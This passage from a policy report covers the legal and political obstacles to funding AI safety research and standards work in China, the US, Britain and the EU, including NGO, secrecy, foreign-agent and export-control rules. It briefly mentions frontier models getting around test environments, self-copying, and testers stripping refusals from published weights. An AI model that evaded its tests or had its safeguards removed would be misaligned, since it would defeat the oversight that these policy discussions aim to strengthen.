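| Bank account | The office's own | The partner's, with separate accounting |
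| Reporting | A plan every December, audited accounts and a published annual report | A report within 30 days of the end |

The partner must be a state body, a "people's organisation" (an official mass organisation such as a trade union), a public institution or a social organisation. Tsinghua qualifies as a public institution. Companies are not on the list, so an AI start-up or consultancy could not be the partner.

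ChinaFile's *What is the Foreign NGO Law* says that a one-off grant also needs a filing. It adds that the ministry had not formally defined a temporary activity and that it was unclear whether short meetings counted. ChinaFile found that by January 2019 a fair number of NGOs had kept programmes going past the one-year limit by filing again each year.

Article 5 is the main obstacle to funding policy work. It forbids overseas NGOs from carrying out or financing "political activities", or harming China's security or national interests, and the law doesn't define these terms. Paying a university to measure how often agents copy themselves looks fairly safe, because the law allows NGOs to work in science and technology, but paying it to campaign for a clause is much riskier. The police decide whether a project is allowed, and if they object they can have the partner stop it.

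The police can also question staff, search offices, copy documents, seize property and inspect bank accounts. They can detain people for up to ten days in serious cases of unregistered work, and for up to 15 days if an NGO has funded political activities or illegally obtained state secrets. The ten-day penalty also applies to Chinese people who knowingly take money from an NGO that hasn't registered or filed. An NGO whose work the police shut down can't return for five years. A foreign programme officer may lose a project and be expelled, but the Chinese researcher remains subject to the same police.

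Under Article 53, foreign universities, academic organisations and institutes of natural science or engineering that cooperate with their Chinese counterparts follow other state rules, although Article 5 still applies to them. The scope of this exemption is unclear. *Foreign NGOs* says it was uncertain, for instance, whether a foreign university needed to register or file before meeting its own alumni in China. A foundation that simply routed its grant through a foreign university would be taking a risk, because the law also bans disguised financing. General support for a joint project that the foreign and Chinese universities designed themselves would be easier to defend.

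### State secrets and espionage

A properly filed grant can still break China's Counter-Espionage Law. The law, revised in 2023, forbids stealing, prying into, buying or illegally providing state secrets or other documents and data that relate to national security and interests. A foreign organisation can commit this offence by paying someone else to do any of these things, even if the organisation has no connection with an intelligence service.

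The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, adds a lower category called "work secrets", which agencies must protect. These are matters from an agency's work that are not state secrets but would do some harm if disclosed.

A funder who wants to influence a standard early will want to see the working draft, but this is the document most likely to cause legal trouble. Ministries circulate drafts privately before publishing them, and a foreigner cannot reliably tell whether a particular draft is secret. A grant agreement can reduce the risk by asking only for original research and published sources, and by stating that the funder does not want unpublished government documents. It should not make payment depend on news from inside a committee.

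### The United States

Under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), anyone who tries to influence American policy from within the United States as the agent of a "foreign principal" may have to register with the Justice Department and publish details of the work. The law firm Covington's guide, *The Foreign Agents Registration Act ("FARA")* (2026), explains that a private foreign person or organisation can be a principal, and that no contract or payment is needed. A "request" may be enough, and so may a single meeting with an official.

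A British foundation could therefore make a Washington think tank its agent by asking it to brief senators on an AI bill. A Chinese institute could likewise make an American visitor its agent by asking for help setting up a meeting with US officials. The person acting in the United States must register, not the foreign body that made the request. An agent of a private foreign body can usually register as a lobbyist instead, which is less burdensome, if the work includes some lobbying and no foreign government is the main beneficiary.

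FARA, which GovInfo reproduces, exempts people who engage only in genuine religious, academic, scientific or similar pursuits. But the regulation in FindLaw's *Exemptions under sections 3(d) and (e) of the Act* withdraws the exemption from anyone who engages in political activities for the foreign principal. FARA's broad definition of these activities includes trying to change American policy. A researcher may publish a study of model evaluations under the exemption, but probably can't rely on it after presenting the study to Congress at a foreign funder's request.

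An article on LexBlog argues that the regulation makes little sense, since someone who did nothing political would usually not need an exemption. Nobody can rely on that argument yet, because there is almost no case law on the exemptions. Inside Political Law's *DOJ Releases FARA Advisory Opinions That Scrutinize Nonprofit Activity* (2022) describes officials taking a close interest in non-profits. According to the LexBlog article, they may look at a group's press releases and social media posts as well as its contracts.

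Enforcement is hard to predict. In February 2025 the Justice Department limited criminal cases to conduct resembling traditional espionage, but in September 2026 it reminded the public of the penalties, according to Mondaq's *FARA's Future*. The department is also considering a rule that would widen some exemptions used by companies and law firms. In late November, *Companies Can Prepare For Likely Changes To FARA Regime* (Bowman and Ginsburg, 2026) still described the changes as likely. Covington notes that prosecutors have at least five years to bring a case, so a grantee who ignores the law in 2026 could face charges under the next president.

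### Britain and the EU

Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme restricts private funders less because it applies to foreign states. The UK Home Office's *Sector-specific guidance on the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme (FIRS)* (2025) defines a foreign power as a head of state, a government or one of its agencies, a regional or local authority, or a governing party. An American foundation is not a foreign power under this definition, and state ownership alone does not make a Chinese university one.

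Someone in Britain who agrees to influence British politics at a foreign power's direction must register within 28 days, and can go to prison for up to two years for not registering. Direction can be an order, or a benefit that depends on doing what the foreign power asks. A stricter tier requires people to register a much wider range of work before they begin it. Research Information's *UK issues guidance to counter foreign interference risks in higher education* names Russia and Iran as the countries in this tier, so ordinary research with Chinese partners falls outside it.

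Britain has no general academic exemption, but most research doesn't have to be registered. The Home Office gives the example of a foreign government that pays a university to study tree-planting. The university must register if the foreign government tells it to propose changes to British policy and the published report doesn't mention this. It need not register if the published report clearly discloses the foreign direction, or if the researchers have full control over their recommendations, even if they present the report to ministers. Canada opened a registry in August 2026, which covers work done "in association with" a foreign state as well as under its direction, according to Mondaq's *Canada's Foreign Influence Registry Is Now In Effect*.

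The EU has no equivalent law in force. The Commission proposed a directive on lobbying for non-EU governments in December 2023. Parliament adopted its position on 27 November 2025 by 392 votes to 88, with 133 abstentions (European Parliament, *Establishing harmonised requirements in the internal market on transparency of interest representation*, 2025), and sent the text to negotiations with the Council. In July 2026, Europalov's *Informasjon i det indre marked*, a Norwegian page that follows EU legislation, still listed that vote as the latest step. Even after the two institutions agree, each member state will have to write the directive into national law.

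When policy researchers work for a foreign government, Parliament's version covers much of what they do, including meetings, consultation responses and drafting policy proposals. It excludes academic research, and The Brussels Times reports that foreign grants unrelated to lobbying would not count as payment. A Brussels institute that commented on an AI standard on behalf of a Chinese ministry would have to register, while one with a grant from a private American foundation probably would not. The Balkan Civil Society Development Network's *Transparency without stigmatisation* warns that the definitions are vague and that governments could use them to brand critics as foreign agents.

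### The Energy Foundation and China's car standards

AI safety funders, who have no long record of their own in China, can learn from the Energy Foundation, an American charity that has worked there since 1999. China issued its first fuel-economy standards for passenger cars in September 2004. They took effect in two phases, in July 2005 and January 2008, and were the third strictest in the world after those of Japan and Europe, according to *China's Fuel Economy Standards for Passenger Vehicles*.

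The foundation worked with institutions that Chinese officials already relied on. One was the China Automotive Technology and Research Center (CATARC), a state body whose standards institute helps prepare national vehicle standards. *Project Updates* (2005), a report from the foundation's China Sustainable Energy Program, describes how CATARC worked on the barriers to hybrid cars and then recommended performance standards for them. Energy Foundation China's *List of Technical Reports of Main Projects* (2014) includes CATARC research on tax incentives for clean fuels, as well as work by an institute of the transport ministry.

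The foundation also paid for evidence on how the rules were working. The 2014 list includes an annual report on the average fuel consumption of new cars by the Innovation Center for Energy and Transportation (iCET), a Chinese non-profit. The Hewlett Foundation's page on its own grants to iCET, *Innovation Center for Energy and Transportation*, calls the group a "key technical advisor" to the government on vehicle and fuel rules. The Energy Foundation's website carries CATARC's *Analysis of Implementation Results* (2008), which covers the fuel-consumption limits. Drafters could therefore see how one version of a standard had performed before writing the next.

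The effect of the money is harder to judge. Energy Foundation China's *20th Anniversary Stories* (2019) claims that the foundation gave "steadfast" support for tighter vehicle-emission and fuel-quality standards. It also reports that a coalition linked to the United Nations gave the foundation an award in 2018 for its help with China VI. That standard limits exhaust pollution from heavy vehicles and is separate from fuel economy. The 2005 project report came out nine months after the first fuel-economy standards, so it can't show that the foundation brought them about. No published evaluation appears to have estimated how much weaker or later those standards would have been without foreign grants.

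Independent assessments are scarce, partly because the people involved worked so closely together. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2015) recommended clearer responsibilities for ministries and better monitoring of vehicle standards. The group included staff of CATARC's standards institute and Gong Huiming of Energy Foundation China. Their article is good evidence of access, but a sceptic would want an assessment from outside the partnership.

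The government also had its own reasons to act. Gong recalls in Energy Foundation China's *Toward Zero Emission Vehicles* (2019) that car sales had been growing by an average of more than 20 per cent a year. China was also importing more and more oil, and officials wanted foreign carmakers to bring better technology and Chinese carmakers to catch up. The grants probably helped officials do what they already wanted to do, with better data and perhaps sooner.

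AI safety has few of these advantages. A laboratory can measure how much fuel a car burns by running it on rollers, so people argue about the limit rather than what the number means, but there is no equivalent measure for loss of control. China could also study decades of fuel-economy rules in other countries, whereas the EU has been able to enforce its duties on advanced models only since August 2026. Chinese leaders now talk about controlling AI, but they have also set targets for spreading agents through the economy, and a strict test could slow that spread.

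The foundation had spent 17 years building relationships in China when the Overseas NGO Law took effect. It then registered a Beijing office under the supervision of the state planning agency, which shows that a foreign charity can still work on policy there. But cleaner engines were never central to the rivalry between China and the United States, whereas an AI safety funder starting now would need an agency willing to supervise work on a technology that both governments treat as a matter of national security.

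### The dispute over funders' influence

AI safety philanthropy has drawn the most criticism in Washington. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid for fellows to work in congressional offices and federal agencies, including some that were shaping AI policy. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics said the fellows drew attention away from harms such as discrimination and toward speculative disasters, and that the licensing rules some safety advocates wanted would protect the largest AI companies from competitors.

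Open Philanthropy and Horizon replied that they were separate organisations and that the fellowship existed because the government lacked technical expertise. The shortage was real, and a fellow can disagree with a funder. But their reply didn't address which subjects get funded. A foundation that pays for twenty studies of loss of control and none of biased hiring software can change the debate, even if it leaves researchers completely free to reach their own conclusions.

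European funders have different priorities, and the European AI & Society Fund pays for much of the work on rights that the Washington critics thought was neglected. One of its grantees says the funding is "structured to maintain our independence", though the statement appears on the fund's own website. Supporters of philanthropy can also point out that technology companies spend far more. Corporate Europe Observatory estimated in 2025 that the companies spent €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, compared with €1.8 million for 14 organisations. The comparison shows that foundations don't dominate the debate in Brussels, but it is weaker evidence about a narrow subject such as loss of control, where one or two foundations may pay for a large share of the independent experts.

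A funder can influence an organisation that depends on it without giving any instructions. Open Philanthropy described one of its grants to the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, as an "exit grant" that would cover about a year of operations. Other grantees can see that support may end, and some may avoid conclusions they expect a funder to dislike. Longer grants and having several funders with different views would both reduce this pressure.

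Publishing grants also helps, but public databases usually list only the recipient, the amount and a sentence or two about the purpose. They rarely show whether the funder suggested the topic or read a draft, which an official would need to know to judge a grantee's advice. A researcher who sends a comment to a foreign regulator can disclose this in a few lines on the first page.

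## How outside input fails or does harm

Outside input can fail or do harm even when a researcher discloses every funder, meets every deadline and supplies a ready-to-use clause. The cause is often politics between states, or what officials and companies do with a text after they adopt it.

### Advice that looks like a rival's strategy

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that the AI industry should slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed it. In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines from China, stop smugglers, and block China's remote use of data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

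Chinese state media responded within two days. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), the Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Its editorial objected in particular to the chip ban, action against distillation (training a smaller model on a stronger model's answers), and tighter security for model weights. ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) reports that the newspaper accused Amodei of wanting to choke off China's progress first and negotiate a slowdown afterwards. China Daily described the three executives' position as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Channel NewsAsia's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

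Chinese officials voiced similar fears that month. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that get around test environments and attack real systems. The state security minister's warning about American models appeared on the same day as the Global Times editorial. On 14 September, when Guo made his remarks, the government released version 3.0 of its safety framework. Even the Global Times argued that excluding China would increase the risk of loss of control. The dispute was mainly about who would set the pace of development, and whether China would have a say.

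The suspicion also had some basis. President Trump rejected a slowdown because he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, and his treasury secretary said nothing else would matter if China took the lead. A Chinese official who read a call for restraint alongside a call for a chip ban could reasonably conclude that the restraint was meant mostly for China.

Amodei was writing largely for Americans, so the reaction to his essay is a poor guide to how a Chinese standards committee would treat a technical comment. There is no public sign that the CAC dropped a clause because of the essay. But it may have made it harder for Chinese experts to argue for limits on training large models, since anyone in Beijing who proposed them that week would have had to explain how the idea differed from Amodei's.

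A proposal is likely to meet the same reaction if it would slow only the other country's companies, if its author works for one of their competitors, or if it comes with a demand for sanctions. A researcher can do better by proposing a duty they also support at home and tying it to a danger that Chinese officials have already described, such as the escapes Wang mentioned. Chinese regulators have accepted delay when they saw a reason for it. In 2023, companies held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished its generative AI rules. Regulators may therefore accept a test that companies must pass before release more readily than a general call to slow down.

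A researcher who supports chip controls can leave that argument out of a comment on agent safety, but shouldn't deny holding the view when asked. Chinese colleagues can read the researcher's other publications, and they, not the researcher, will have to defend the contact.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. According to KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026), China and the United States were making progress at the time on safety talks and on a system for notifying each other of AI incidents. But the draft threatened to make contact between their laboratories harder.

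Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- The developer used at least 10^26 floating-point operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

Core technology includes a model's weights, source code and architecture. The draft would also ban exports of models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive class of data.

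The parameter test matters more than the compute test for now. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the compute threshold. Four Chinese models had more than 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. More will probably follow, since The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba said in September it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion.

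The two tests give such different results because many Chinese developers use a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the model processes each token. One of the four models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, has 2.4 trillion parameters, but its name indicates that only 95 billion are active at a time. The rule of thumb for training compute, *C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*, then uses the active number for *N*. To reach the threshold, Alibaba would need this many tokens of training data:

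*D* ≈ 10^26 / (6 × 95 × 10^9) ≈ 1.75 × 10^14

That is about 175 trillion tokens. A model that used all 2.4 trillion parameters for every token would get there after about 7 trillion.

Read literally, the draft's ranking test could bring a Chinese model under the controls because a joint safety evaluation placed it among the world's ten safest. The draft doesn't name a ranking body, and its criteria include safety performance as well as general ability and use.

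#### What the draft could mean for joint evaluations

One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, including exports already under way. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the list that came with such an interim duty. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), gives licensing model weights for use abroad as an example of what a company must register.

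The table applies these rules to four ways of safety-testing a Chinese model that meets one of the three tests. None of the published explanations mentions safety testing, so the entries are inferences from the general rules.

| Arrangement | Duty since 16 October 2026 | If the draft becomes final |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign tester uses the developer's online service | Apparently none | Outside the controls |
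| A foreign tester downloads weights that are already public | Apparently none | Outside the controls |
| The developer sends unreleased weights to a foreign institute | Registration | Licence, perhaps automatic |
| A Chinese partner sends abroad a listed tool for generating malicious code | Registration | Ban |

Testers most need the third arrangement before a release, because an online service may show them only the model's refusals. Once the weights are public, testers can remove those refusals, but by then anyone else can too.

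The ministry has promised automatic licences for joint research that uses overseas resources and for work on international standards. According to Global Times, these exports could go ahead once registered. A British institute could argue that testing an unreleased model is joint research, but the ministry might call it a transfer to a foreign government. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to treat the promised exemptions as in force.

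Registration has not stopped Chinese companies from sharing models so far. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* cites a 22 October state-media report that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. State media had an interest in showing that the system worked smoothly. Releasing weights to everyone is also less sensitive than giving unreleased weights to a foreign institute.

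Anyone could comment by email, fax or post until 15 November, and the ministries invited opinions on the thresholds and exemptions. A safety institute could have asked them to name safety evaluations among the cases for automatic licences. The ministries do not appear to have published a final text by early December. In *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), posted on 1 December, Yulchon expected the ministries to settle the scope after the consultation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still described the controls as a proposal.

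The previous revision took 194 days to go from draft to final version, longer than the comment period might suggest. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* dates the draft to 2 January 2025, and the ministries issued the final version on 15 July. At the same pace, the AI controls would become final in late April 2027. In its published answers, the ministry invites companies to consult it about registration, so a Chinese laboratory can use the time to ask how it would treat a safety test. The ministry also promised extra help for exports needed for joint rule-making among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed in 2025, so an institute in a member country may have an easier route.

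### American restrictions on the same work

American rules can stop a joint project even if China allows it. The US government added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to its Entity List in March 2025, a month after the academy helped launch CnAISDA. Organisations under American jurisdiction generally can't transfer controlled technology to a listed body without a licence. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* points out that the list doesn't forbid non-commercial contact, but that the limits are unclear for a technical subject such as AI. A university lawyer who can't tell whether a shared test counts as a transfer may advise against the project.

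Pressure on universities has grown since then. According to a Shenzhen government trade bulletin from August 2026, the US Defense Department demanded that 30 universities audit their work with institutions on the "1286 list". The list is named after a section of a defence law and covers foreign institutions that the department considers a risk to American research. Access to American models can also change suddenly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though it later lifted the restrictions. While in force, the restrictions could have excluded British evaluators as well as Chinese ones.

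Researchers can reduce the need for transfers by publishing a test that each side can run on its own models. Each laboratory keeps its weights and publishes its results. The Shanghai AI Laboratory did something close to this when it used Inspect, evaluation software from Britain's AI Security Institute, for a study of frontier risks. But outsiders still have to trust that the other laboratory ran the test properly, and doubt about that is often why they want a joint evaluation.

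### Promises that companies don't keep

Foreign researchers may count a Chinese company's signature on a safety pledge as a success before the company has acted on it. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish a safety framework. AI Frontiers reported later that year that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. DeepSeek signed the separate Chinese pledge of December 2024 but was missing from the second round in July 2025.

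A Chinese company may have published a policy since that article came out. But under the 2026 proposal for frontier safety policies in China, regulators would require them, which suggests that voluntary adoption was still limited. The November 2026 convention on AI agents is too new to have a track record.

Western companies did better on publication, but their record is uneven too. Most of the large American signatories published a framework. xAI had only a draft at the deadline and published the final version in August 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Anthropic kept a public policy but dropped its main safety pledge in 2026. AI Frontiers calls compliance with the Seoul commitments "patchy" worldwide, so a foreign researcher who criticises only the Chinese signatories will sound partisan.

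The bigger difference now is in the law. The European Commission can fine developers of the most advanced models for breaking the AI Act, whatever they promised in Seoul, while Chinese regulators have no comparable rule on dangerous capabilities to enforce. They do get quick results when they make something compulsory. According to state media, DeepSeek and MiniMax complied with the export registration duty within a week. Filling in a form is far easier than testing a model for biological risks, but the comparison suggests that Chinese companies pay more attention to a filing duty than to a pledge.

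A pledge is unlikely to change much if it sets no deadline, requires no published document and doesn't say what happens when a company breaks it. A researcher who helps draft one can ask that it require each company to publish a policy by a set date. The researcher can then check every signatory, American or Chinese, against the same short list of questions. If a company tests its models but won't publish the results, a regulator could still require the company to file them.

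### Safety powers and censorship

The October export draft shows how officials can use safety to justify restrictions that serve other purposes. The commerce ministry said the AI rules would keep AI under human control, and banning exports of tools that write malicious code fits that aim. But the draft also restricts exports of technology for voiceprint recognition and for translating Chinese and ethnic minority languages. A model can also be covered because it is widely used, since "global call volume" is one of the ranking criteria. ChinaTalk reads many of the AI items as protecting Chinese intellectual property and others as serving state security.

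Critics of foreign involvement can similarly argue that a foreigner who improves China's domestic testing system gives the CAC better tools for censorship and some scientific respectability. The CAC censors online content and also leads most of the drafting on AI. GB/T 45654 lists inciting subversion as a safety risk, and regulators can refuse to register a model that fails testing. Developers also use much the same training to make a model refuse questions about nerve agents and about the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

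Defenders of foreign involvement reply that tests for severe risks can be kept separate from content control. Testing whether someone can stop an agent doesn't reveal how the agent answers political questions. The CAC also doesn't need foreign help to censor, since it was censoring long before anyone offered it tests for dangerous abilities such as self-replication. If foreign researchers refused to help, the censorship would continue, and a model with dangerous abilities could go untested before people around the world download it.

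The reply is convincing for some measures but not for others.

| Measure | How a censor could use it | How a drafter could limit this |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of an agent's stop function | Hardly at all | No special wording needed |
| Tests for self-copying | Hardly at all | No special wording needed |
| Question banks on weapons | By adding political questions | Name the permitted subjects in the clause |
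| Identity codes for agents | By tracing what a user did | Identify the provider and the agent, but not the user |
| Monitoring of users' questions | By finding people who discuss banned subjects | Leave it out |
| Power to refuse registration | By citing safety to block a model for its political answers | Require written reasons and a retest by another laboratory |

The last measure is the hardest to separate from politics. Even if the test is purely about biology, the agency applying it also has political concerns, and the company may not be able to tell which concern decided the matter. Written reasons would help only if the agency gave honest ones. A foreign commenter can suggest such a safeguard but cannot enforce it.

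Some critics would object even if a test had no use for censorship, because working with the CAC lends it legitimacy. A researcher can limit that legitimacy by commenting on one clause under their own name and declining to endorse the whole document. Someone who thinks any cooperation with a censor is wrong will still object, more because of complicity than consequences. Researchers who take part should at least focus on tests of what a system does, and should be prepared to withdraw support if officials insist on adding user monitoring to the same clause.

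### The risk to Chinese partners

A Chinese colleague has to live with the consequences of contact with a foreign researcher, who can withdraw. China's foreign-funding and secrecy laws can expose the colleague to a police investigation, and political attention can change during a research project. Someone who began working with an American laboratory's safety team in 2025 might have seen the state security minister describe that laboratory's models in September 2026 as a threat to critical infrastructure.

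Chinese officials can intervene after the parties have agreed on a deal, even if the Chinese party has moved abroad. In December 2025 Meta signed an agreement to buy Manus, a Chinese AI agent start-up that had moved to Singapore. Chinese authorities reviewed the sale, and the companies had to reverse it. A research partnership involves far less money and technology, so the comparison is loose. But a Chinese scientist abroad may still have family, colleagues or a former employer in China to consider.

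Partners also face risks from the American side. The United States put the Beijing Academy on its Entity List even though the academy took part in an international safety network. The listing may discourage foreigners from working with the academy's safety researchers, who could then lose contacts abroad because of a decision about their employer.

Foreign organisations can put their local partners at greater risk by boasting about their influence. If a grant report to a donor in California describes a Chinese professor as a "channel" to a ministry, Chinese officials could take it as evidence that the professor was working for foreigners. The professor's proposal may also lose support if colleagues see it as an American idea. Partners should therefore see any public description of the work before it appears and be able to remove their names, or stop the project without explaining why.

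This caution can conflict with the duty to tell officials who is behind a comment. The foreign organisation can respect both by making every disclosure that the law or the receiving agency requires, while keeping the partner's name out of its publicity. If a project requires hiding the foreign role from Chinese officials, the foreign organisation should drop it, because the Chinese partner would be the one facing the police if officials found out.
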